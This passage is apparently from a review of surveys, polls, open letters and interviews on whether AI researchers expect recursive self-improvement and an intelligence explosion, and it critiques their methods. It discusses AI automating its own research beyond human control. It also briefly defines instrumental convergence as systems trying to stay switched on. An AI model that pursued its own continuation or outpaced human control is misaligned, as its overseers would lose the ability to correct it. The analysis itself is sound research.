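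Another set of questions bears on whether extra researchers, human or artificial, would speed up AI progress much. Grace's team listed five inputs to progress over the previous decade: researchers' effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents estimated how much slower progress would have been with half as much of each. For computing, "half" meant that costs fell half as far on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold drop in price would instead have been tenfold.

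Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. This gives only weak support to people who expect limited computing power to hold back an automated research workforce, because respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues read the fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing drives nearly all progress. More people than they expected also answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. In addition, the question was about halving human researchers' effort, which is very different from adding a million artificial researchers.

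### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 wave, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, but FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after it, because occupations consist of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans operations and makes incisions. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the surgeon's tasks, and the same goes for every other occupation.

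Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. They mention that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after several questions about particular jobs, and picturing a robot surgeon may make automation seem harder than the abstract phrase "every task" does. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would replace people, although they were told to consider only feasibility. The gap was more than 60 years in each of the first three waves and, according to Portfolio, 56 years in the fourth.

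The format of the question also made a large difference. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, and they gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by 2040. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years, or by 2057.

The same person could easily give both kinds of answer. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI is about twenty years away. Asked when it will be 50 percent likely, she writes "20 years". Asked instead for the chance within 20 years, she might write "30 percent", because the subject is uncertain and a lower number feels suitably cautious. Her curve would then not reach 50 percent until much later. Nobody knows which format comes closer to what people believe, so Grace's team gives the two equal weight.

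Grace's team turned the replies into one date by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. To estimate the timeline indirectly, Grace's team also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL.

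Changes between waves are more reliable than any single date because almost all the questions stayed the same. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 sample did, in 34 years rather than 37. The shift toward earlier dates was therefore substantial, but at 13 years it was smaller than the 17-year difference between the two question formats.

### Opposite conclusions from the same survey

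Some survey results could be cited as evidence that AI researchers are skeptical of self-improvement. In 2022, 67 percent of respondents did not call the argument for an intelligence explosion likely. In 2023, the median researcher saw only a 10 percent chance of vastly better machines within two years of HLMI, and researchers did not expect the full automation of labor until 2116.

A writer with the opposite aim could report that 54 percent of respondents in 2022 gave the argument at least even odds. The writer could also report that in 2023 the median researcher saw an 80 percent chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within thirty years of HLMI, and that respondents expected HLMI by 2047, or by 2040 if they answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

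Each of these numbers is correct. The 67 percent and the 54 percent overlap because both include the 21 percent who answered "about even chance". The dates come from different questions, and the two-year and thirty-year figures describe different events. If one number has to stand for the whole distribution, a better choice is the 73 percent who picked one of the three middle answers in 2022, giving the argument between a 21 and an 80 percent chance of being correct.

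Wanting slower progress is also different from doubting that AI will become powerful. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose faster progress. Portfolio reports 34 percent for each in 2024, with support for "much slower" up from 5 to 9 percent. The question was about AI progress as a whole, so the answers don't show how many would want to slow self-improvement in particular. But a sizable minority of published researchers would like the field to slow down, which would make little sense if they thought powerful AI was out of reach.

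### Criticisms of the sample

Critics most often complain that 85 percent of the people invited in 2023 did not reply, and that those who did may have been unusually interested in AI's dramatic possibilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers optimistic about the field's potential. Other critics suspect that people worried about extinction were more eager to take part.

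Grace answers these points in AI Impacts' account of the methods. She argues that a 15 percent response rate is normal for such a large mailing, and a comparable recent survey of AI researchers got only 4 percent. The invitation described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit over a question they disliked. Only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the matter little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

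These replies are a good answer to the charge that activists produced the headline figure on extinction. They are less decisive about an intelligence explosion, since someone with no interest in AI risk can still hold a firm view on feedback loops. Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. She doubts that the share is so high and thinks the effect would be small in any case. But 10 percent of the non-respondents in 2023 would be nearly 1,600 people. In the most extreme case, if all of them had responded and called the argument unlikely, the share giving that answer would have risen from 46 percent to about 65 percent. The true effect is surely much smaller, but the surveys cannot rule out that a modest majority of researchers doubt the argument.

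Critics have also questioned the surveys' funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Another objection is that researchers have no special skill at prediction. Grace and colleagues largely accept this and describe the forecasts as educated guesses. The objection matters less for finding out what researchers believe, because a survey can accurately record an opinion that turns out to be wrong.

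The team used public information to compare 369 people who had replied in 2023 with 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. Citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, so the lower response rate among highly cited researchers probably did not distort those forecasts much.

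The shortage of company researchers is harder to dismiss. According to Portfolio, Grace's team thinks the 2024 wave probably underrepresents people at the companies that train the most capable models, because those companies are publishing less at the venues the survey draws names from. If "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies, as Field and colleagues' interviewees said, the surveys miss many of the people most likely to expect an intelligence explosion, and have missed more of them as the companies have published less.

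## Smaller polls, staff surveys and open letters of 2025 and 2026

The AI Impacts surveys asked how AI might speed up technology as a whole, and they reached relatively few people at the companies that train the most capable models. Several smaller sources from 2025 and 2026 partly fill those gaps. The online cybersecurity publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers explicitly about recursive self-improvement. Three said it would never happen, and 27 said it already exists. More than a thousand company employees have also signed a public letter about the pace of AI, though the letter and a later paper by prominent researchers are worded more cautiously than some press accounts of them.

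### Whether current methods are enough

AAAI, the society whose 2009 panel doubted an intelligence explosion, published a new presidential panel report in early 2025. For the report, it polled its members on the future of AI research, and 475 replied. In a widely reported result, 76 percent thought scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60 percent thought human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and facts instead of patterns learned from data.

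Journalists compared these answers with the predictions of company leaders. Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI could come as early as 2026, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. Fortune concluded that most academics seemed to agree with LeCun. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reported that many researchers considered the companies' claims marketing spin.

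The AAAI result is relevant to that dispute, but it is weak evidence of what researchers think about self-improvement. Scaling up means training larger models of the same kind with more data and computing power. A researcher could think this will fall short of AGI and still expect AI systems to help find better methods. She could also think that AI research doesn't require AGI, since it happens mostly on computers and many of its results are easy to measure. Conversely, a researcher who expects scaling to produce AGI might expect steady progress with no feedback loop. The split of 76 to 24 percent therefore can't be used to count how many respondents doubt self-improvement and how many believe in it.

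The phrase "current approaches" also limits how long the result stays useful. Members who answered in early 2025 could not have judged the systems of late 2026, and one researcher might call a change in training methods scaling while another calls it a new approach. AAAI's membership also matters for interpreting the result, because it includes many people who work on planning, logic and other alternatives to language models.

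In the same poll, 77 percent of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with acceptable risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. They could hold this preference about what to work on whether they thought AGI was impossible, distant or dangerous.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, who later led the interviews with 25 researchers, asked a similar question with a definition of AGI that makes the answers more relevant. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 replies (10 percent). The people he emailed also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Two thirds of those who replied were academics.

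Field defined AGI as AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". Such a system could presumably do AI research, so expecting AGI in this sense comes close to expecting machines to replace AI researchers. Only 27 percent of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce it. The others may have been neutral or thought it would take a new paradigm, so they did not necessarily consider it impossible.

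Another of Field's statements, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", comes closer to measuring dismissal, and 42 percent of respondents agreed with it. Agreeing involves both a forecast and a judgment about priorities, so two researchers who expect AGI in forty years could give opposite answers if one of them thinks that is a short time to prepare. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement was 3.18 among academics, 2.93 among people in industry and 1.86 among AI safety researchers. But only 18 respondents worked in industry and 10 in AI safety, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so these differences are only a rough guide.

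None of the nine statements in the survey was about self-improvement. Field drew them from transcripts of 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts about the case for worrying about AI. Field had a language model extract the main objections, then reworded the top nine as statements. The absence of self-improvement from the list is weak evidence that disbelief in it was not one of the most common reasons for dismissing the risk, though the interviews may have spent little time on the subject.

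Field also asked when people should build AGI. Seven percent said never, 42 percent said eventually but not soon, 28 percent said soon but not as fast as possible, and 23 percent favored developing more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. Most respondents were therefore willing to see someone build a machine that outdoes the best scientists, although nearly half wanted to delay it or never build it.

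The respondents who worried least about catastrophe tended to know least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would try to do some of the same things, such as stay switched on. Field concluded that unfamiliarity helps explain the lack of concern. But lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who sees little substance in a subject has little reason to read about it.

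### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews ran its poll online from 1 to 9 October 2026. All 103 participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints that had not been peer reviewed. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 43.7 percent of the participants were from Europe, 26.2 percent from Asia and 21.4 percent from North America.

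According to Playtech, recursive self-improvement meant that a system helps create a more capable version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human involvement. Participants estimated when this would happen. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 26.2% | 27 |
| Within two years | 21.4% | 22 |
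| In three to 25 years | 35% | 36 |
| Never | 2.9% | 3 |
| Answers that Playtech leaves out | about 14.5% | 15 |

The 15 missing answers may include "don't know" and "more than 25 years", which was an option in the poll's question about superintelligence. Even if all 15 people thought recursive self-improvement was more than 25 years away, only 18 of the 103, or 17.5 percent, would have considered it that distant or impossible.

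Only three of the 103 respondents answered "never", which is the most direct polling evidence that few researchers consider self-improving AI impossible. Even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share who would say "never" could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 8 percent. The sample probably was not random, since people who consider the subject silly are less likely to answer a poll about it. Playtech gives no response rate and cautions that the results do not represent a consensus of the scientific community.

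The answers of the 27 people who said that recursive self-improvement already exists are harder to interpret. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, Alliancy's French account of the same poll, describes AI accelerating its own development with *minimal* human intervention, and reports that a quarter of participants thought this already possible. Reduced involvement is much easier to achieve than minimal involvement. A company where AI writes most of the code has already reduced human involvement, even if people still choose the experiments and decide what to train.

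AI companies also disagree about how much autonomy recursive self-improvement requires, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He considers this a kind of recursive self-improvement, but says that attempts to have models train and improve other models have brought minor gains rather than big creative leaps. He could therefore have answered "it already exists" in a survey while doubting that an intelligence explosion was near.

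Only 5.9 percent of the poll's participants, or about six people, said that superintelligence exists, so at least 21 of the 27 must have thought that AI was already improving itself without having reached superintelligence. They could not have meant that an intelligence explosion had already happened, although some may have thought one was beginning.

The poll also shows why AAAI's question about scaling is a poor substitute for one about self-improvement. Alliancy reports that 69.6 percent of participants, about 71 people, thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough. Forty-nine said that recursive self-improvement already existed or would exist within two years. With only 103 participants, at least 17 must have given both answers.

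Participants were less sure about AGI. Cybernews defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. By that definition, 22.3 percent said AGI exists and 3.9 percent said nobody could build it. While 52.4 percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 percent thought they might be. The AAAI poll's comparable figure was 76 percent, but the two polls used different samples and wording, so the lower figure here doesn't establish that skepticism about current methods has fallen.

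When asked whether a system capable of self-improvement could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4 percent of participants said this was very plausible, 33.3 percent said it was somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent said it was not plausible at all. For the most advanced systems, 39.2 percent wanted slower development, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace.

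Wanting AI development to slow down is still weak evidence that someone believes in a runaway loop. When participants chose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 percent picked misuse by people, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, 28.2 percent picked broader effects, such as economic disruption and concentrated power, and 20.4 percent picked AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend. Someone who worries mainly about misuse could want slower development even if she expects progress to remain steady.

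### Surveys of company staff

People who build the most capable models see unreleased systems and know how their colleagues use them. Their answers are therefore valuable, even though their employers choose the questions and decide what to publish.

Anthropic asked 130 of its employees how much AI had raised their output, and the typical respondent estimated that it was about four times what it would have been without AI. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports this result, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company acknowledged that these figures probably overstate the real gain, since more code is not necessarily better.

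The estimates are strong evidence that employees find AI useful in their work, but much weaker evidence of how fast research is moving. To answer, each employee had to imagine doing the same job without tools they now use for much of the working day. An engineer who produces four times as many scripts may also be running experiments she would previously have skipped as unimportant. If so, her output has risen much more than her number of useful discoveries.

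Anthropic has also polled employees on whether a particular model could replace an entry-level researcher, and included the polls in its system cards, the reports on abilities and risks released with new models. This question is closer to the claim that AI can replace researchers, but the answers are easy to misread. Employees who say no may still expect the next model to manage the job, so their answer isn't a sign that they doubt AI R&D automation. Entry-level researchers often work on problems that someone senior has picked, so a model could replace them while having little research taste, and employees who say yes may still think that people will be needed to choose the research questions.

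Neither kind of question covers whether AI progress will accelerate. An employee could report a fourfold gain in output and expect AI to replace junior researchers, yet still expect each further improvement to be harder to find than the last.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared in July 2026. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* later reported more than 1,250 signatories, including researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines.

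The signers said that AI could bring a "dramatically better future" but that this was not guaranteed. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight. They added that the world lacks the technical and political means to control the pace of progress across all the leading companies.

In the passages Information Age quotes, the signers ask for the ability to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. Information Age described them as begging the American government to slow AI down, which is a stronger request. Someone could sign because they wanted a slowdown immediately, or because they opposed one now but thought the world should be able to arrange one later.

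Those passages also don't mention self-improvement. They suggest that the signers expect rapid progress, because someone who thought AI was about to stall would have little reason to want a way to slow it. But rapid progress doesn't require a feedback loop. Human researchers with growing budgets and larger data centers could also move faster than governments can respond.

Signers' comments differ in strength. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that within four years AI had gone from understanding language to superhuman software engineering and faster scientific research. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warned that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Kim Stachenfeld of Google said only that it was important to understand the consequences of technology applied on a massive scale where the stakes could be high, which even someone who dismisses the idea of an intelligence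 explosion could accept.

The letter is good evidence that over a thousand people inside the companies are concerned about the pace of AI. It can't show what percentage of employees share that concern, and some signers may not do research. Other employees may have agreed with the letter but not signed it because they feared for their careers.

### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues deals with self-improvement much more directly. Its 22 authors were an even less representative sample than the letter's signers, and several have studied the subject for years. Four list a company among their affiliations: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and the economist Anton Korinek, who also works at the University of Virginia. The others are mostly at universities, research institutes and policy organizations.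 They include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

Horvitz co-chaired the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009, but in 2026 he signed a text that calls preparing for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority. His signature doesn't prove that he changed his mind, because the 2009 report gave the views of the panel as a whole.

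According to the paper, full automation of AI R&D within the next few years "should be taken seriously". It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, complete research projects that now take months. It predicts that AI R&D will be automated before most other work, partly because companies have a strong commercial reason to automate it and unmatched data on how their own researchers work.

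They think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. They describe a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying the evidence makes one likely.

The authors also name obstacles that could stop the process, and they say how much is known about each:

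- **Diminishing returns:** New discoveries may become harder to make. The evidence suggests this would not prevent an explosion, but the authors warn that it comes from limited data and simplified models.
- **Computing power and data:** Evidence on the compute bottleneck is mixed. Data could hold progress back more in subjects such as biology, where real-world feedback is slow, than in programming.
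- **Tasks that resist automation:** Indirect evidence suggests that these need not prevent an explosion if other tasks are automated quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult.
- **Slow processes:** Some training runs take three months or more. The authors know of no direct evidence on how much these delays would limit progress.

Press coverage left out some of this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported for Axios that the authors say models able to automate their own improvement "will" create an intelligence explosion. The authors wrote that such models could do so. Olson did add further down that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

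He also mentioned their scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The scenario assumes that AI has fully automated AI R&D, that the returns to research stay as high as estimates for three subfields suggest, and that no other bottleneck slows progress. On those assumptions, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A reader who saw only the word "weeks" could easily mistake this conditional calculation for a forecast.

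A jointly written text also hides differences among its authors. One might put the chance of an explosion at 20 percent and another at 80 percent, and both could accept the word "could". They clearly all think an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for.

### Whether company staff gain from these claims

Critics have good reason to ask whether people at AI companies exaggerate what their systems will do. Fortune pointed out in 2025 that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. A company that seems close to automating research can attract investors, which benefits employees who own shares. The same incentives could inflate the productivity figures that companies collect from their own staff.

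But the letter and the September paper call for restraint, which is an unusual way to market a product. A binding slowdown would delay new models and could give competitors time to catch up. Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider requiring companies to disclose how far they have automated their research and how they divide spending between people and computing power. That information would help outsiders judge whether an explosion is likely. Companies that knew their claims were empty would risk exposure by inviting such inspection.

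Some critics answer that restraint can be profitable. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, made this case in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, published after Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed slower progress in September 2026. She noted that most business customers don't use the newest models, so AI companies could save billions in training costs and sell what they already have. New regulation might also hurt Chinese developers and those who release their models for anyone to download, both of whom undercut the leading companies' prices. In China, critics called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

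This answer is more convincing about chief executives than about the others involved. Executives can endorse a slowdown in general terms and still influence its details, and their companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a small competitor cannot. An ordinary employee gains much less from regulation that protects the company's market share, and a pause could put her project on hold. The motive also doesn't fit Barto or Geoffrey Hinton, who list only university or research-institute affiliations on the paper. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade, which is a sacrifice for someone trying to promote the company.

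Field and colleagues' interviewees said that people who expect transformative AI are more likely to join the companies building it. If so, these employees may have held their views before they owned any shares. Their financial interest is still a reason to check their evidence carefully, particularly where only the company can see the data, but it is a poor reason to assume that they don't believe what they say.

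Skeptics can also benefit from their position. Academics who work on alternatives to language models benefit if funders think current methods are reaching their limits, and businesses that sell AI services may prefer customers not to be alarmed. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS there was "a significant amount of hyperbole" in the concern about recursive self-improvement. He may be right, but he spoke as a commentator, so he doesn't count as a skeptical AI researcher.

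A bigger problem with using public statements to gauge opinion is that some people get much more attention than others. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers whose write-up complained that the field's wide range of views was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies. The complaint applies to warnings as well as promises, because a statement signed by Hinton or a chief scientist gets far more coverage than the views of a researcher who thinks the question isn't worth a letter.

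## Interviews on why researchers believe or doubt

Polls and signed statements record researchers' conclusions but little of their reasoning. Three interview studies recorded more of it, and all let participants speak anonymously. Two were small and date from 2024. For the third, Field and colleagues held 25 interviews in August and September 2025. Hardly any participants denied that AI could help to improve AI. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could judge which research ideas are good and how much an automated workforce could achieve with limited computing power.

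### Two studies from 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on one-hour interviews with eight researchers and engineers. Owen did the work for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute. He found participants through their publications, his professional contacts and referrals. Four had experience with large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects.

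Owen asked participants how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. Two expected coding assistants to keep improving but to affect research only modestly. One participant thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent would already be very optimistic. Four expected assistants to become much more helpful but to fully take over few tasks. The other two expected to describe an experiment in ordinary language and have an AI agent write the code and run it. Based on how they said they spent their time, this could automate half of their work or more. In a shorter version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen called this forecast "meaningful AI self-improvement", although people would still choose the experiments.

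By late 2026, two of the five years had passed, and AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies. So the forecast of agents that write code from a description has held up better than the forecast of slightly better assistants. This doesn't show that research has sped up as much as coding has.

All eight participants thought coding and debugging would be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The table lists each obstacle they raised and how many of the people who raised it expected AI to improve substantially on it within five years.

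| Obstacle | Raised by | Expected substantial improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Making use of long texts and codebases | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

Reliability matters in research partly because an unreliable agent's negative results are hard to interpret. If an agent tries a new model design and reports that the design failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake, and she may have to repeat much of the work to find out.

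Owen also described two specific tasks and asked what would change if AI could do them on its own. In one, the AI would replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the results. In the other, it would find an obscure bug in code that runs on graphics processors. Five participants thought an agent that could do the first task would significantly speed up AI research, and six thought the same about the second. One said that an agent able to run such experiments would automate work that takes up 60 percent of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months.

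The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years also doubted that solving these tasks would speed up research much. They may have expected the same AI systems as everyone else but disagreed about how useful those systems would be. One participant argued that writing the code yourself is part of understanding a new experiment, because you notice every decision and remember it when something goes wrong. A researcher who delegates the coding would save time but might understand the results less well.

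In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a more extreme case, in which AI had already taken over all the work. The results appear in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee, and each copy has that person's skills but thinks 30 times as fast. The company thus has 900 times as much mental labor. It has enough computing power to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments and training grows at the usual rate.

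Each participant estimated how long a given number of years' progress would take under these conditions. The last column shows the ratio of the two lengths of time.

| Participant | Progress at the normal pace, and time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years in 4 to 5 | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years in 10 | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times |
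| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarizes the range as 2 to 20 times, though the lowest estimate is 1.5. Even the highest is far below 900. Most participants attributed this to a compute bottleneck, because experiments take time to run and extra workers can't make them finish sooner. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

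Participants disagreed about how much more an automated workforce could learn from the same number of experiments. One thought that competent researchers already choose their experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI workers might find more of those. Estimates of the gain from better allocating staff and computing power ranged from 5 percent to a hundredfold.

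Three of Owen's participants also named computing power as an obstacle, but they meant the computing power that AI agents themselves need, which a company might prefer to use for experiments and larger models. The 2024 scenario gave the copies their own computing power, so its participants were talking only about the computing power needed for experiments.

The scenario also provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement, because the copies start with the same abilities as the people they replace and nothing in the scenario makes them more capable over time. The estimates mostly show how much the five participants thought replacing the researchers would speed up progress. However, one participant described a feedback loop in which the company would train its next AI systems to match the combined output of all the copies. Participant 4's figures suggest that progress would be fast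 at first and then slow down, while the figures from participants 1 and 5 suggest that it would accelerate.

Forethought warns that the five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks and best represent researchers who already expected fairly quick progress. Even so, most of them thought the compute bottleneck would hold back an automated company. One was glad to hear that others agreed, because an explosion driven by software alone sounded "terrifying". That relief suggests this researcher still considered such an explosion possible.

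### How Field and colleagues ran the 2025 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 of them (about 14 percent) took part. Seven worked at frontier companies, which train the most capable general models, and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team deliberately sought contrarians and asked participants to recommend people with different views. In this way it could recruit critics who had thought hard about self-improvement, but probably not people who considered the subject silly and ignored the invitation.

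Severin Field conducted the interviews, which had 14 core questions and optional follow-ups. He began by telling participants that the study explored how AI might accelerate AI research. He asked how they expected this to happen, then whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a year. Next he asked whether they could imagine a positive feedback loop, and if they expected an intelligence explosion or were skeptical of parts of the idea. Later questions covered what companies would do with such systems, what risks the systems would bring and how governments might respond.

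Field gave participants an example of a feedback loop before they discussed an intelligence explosion, and then invited them to find fault with the idea. The interviews are therefore useful for collecting objections, but they are weak evidence of how often researchers would raise the idea or the objections on their own.

Field turned the transcripts into counts by labeling recurring ideas, a method called coding. He developed the labels as he read and worked alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have labeled the same passages the same way. For the charts, a language model helped extract quotations and classify each participant's position, including whether the person stated or only implied it.

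The counts show how many participants brought up a subject, not how many held a view about it. For example, five participants described data as a limit on progress. The other 20 may have thought there was plenty of data, or the subject may not have come up.

The numbers also can't show how common a view is among AI researchers. Even if the sample had been random, a view expressed by two of 25 people (8 percent) could plausibly be held by anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent of researchers. The sample was not random, and the views of the 157 people who did not take part are unknown. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable because they compare only nine academics with seven company researchers.

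### How many dismissed the idea

Field and colleagues count two participants who clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But elsewhere in the paper, when discussing how capable a system must be before it can improve itself without help, they write that all but one participant acknowledged the possibility. The two counts are consistent only if one participant dismissed the idea in practice but granted it in principle.

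In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay for general readers, Field (2026) makes a stronger claim than either count supports. He writes that the researchers "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible" and debate only its timing, speed and mechanisms and what to do about it. This is hard to reconcile with two clear dismissals, or even one, but it is closer to the truth for the group as a whole, since at least 23 of the 25 did not clearly reject the idea.

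Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) made the agreement sound even stronger, reporting that all but two of the 25 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues mention two participants who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" and the two who dismissed recursive self-improvement, but neither detail shows that the other 23 thought an explosion could happen. Someone might dislike the term because it sounds sensational and still expect extremely fast progress, while someone else might accept recursive self-improvement but expect each round to bring smaller gains.

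Sixteen participants voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, and Semafor made only two exceptions, so at least 14 of the 23 people it counted in favor had such doubts too. Its sentence may still be true, since Semafor wrote only "could", but a reader would probably conclude that nearly all the researchers expected an explosion.

Field's essay and the paper he wrote with Douglas and Krueger also describe the doubts slightly differently. The essay describes the 16 as skeptical about positive feedback, the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement, while the paper describes them as skeptical about explosive growth. The difference matters because feedback can be real and still too weak to cause an explosion, as Ord's equation shows. The paper's wording is safer to rely on because it makes the weaker claim.

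Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 must have held this view while also expressing technical doubts about explosive growth. The most common worries were that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI (18 transcripts) and that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it (17). Both could happen if AI research became only a few times faster, which helps explain why people who doubted an explosion still worried.

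### What believers and doubters disagreed about

Much of the disagreement was about whether existing methods would be enough. According to Field, of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labor of human AI researchers, and the others saw large obstacles. He found that participants who doubted that recursive self-improvement was near did so most often because they thought it would take a breakthrough, for instance in memory, creativity or research taste.

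Fifteen participants, including both believers and doubters, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants said that AI can already produce large numbers of ideas, so the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad.

One PhD student explained why recognizing valuable research ideas might stay hard for AI. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the valuable ones in advance. Machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they may be especially bad at spotting exceptions. A researcher at a frontier company was more hopeful about the same difficulty. This researcher thought that self-improvement would begin in earnest once models could evaluate and rank their own answers, which they had only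 recently begun to do, and that human time would then stop limiting progress.

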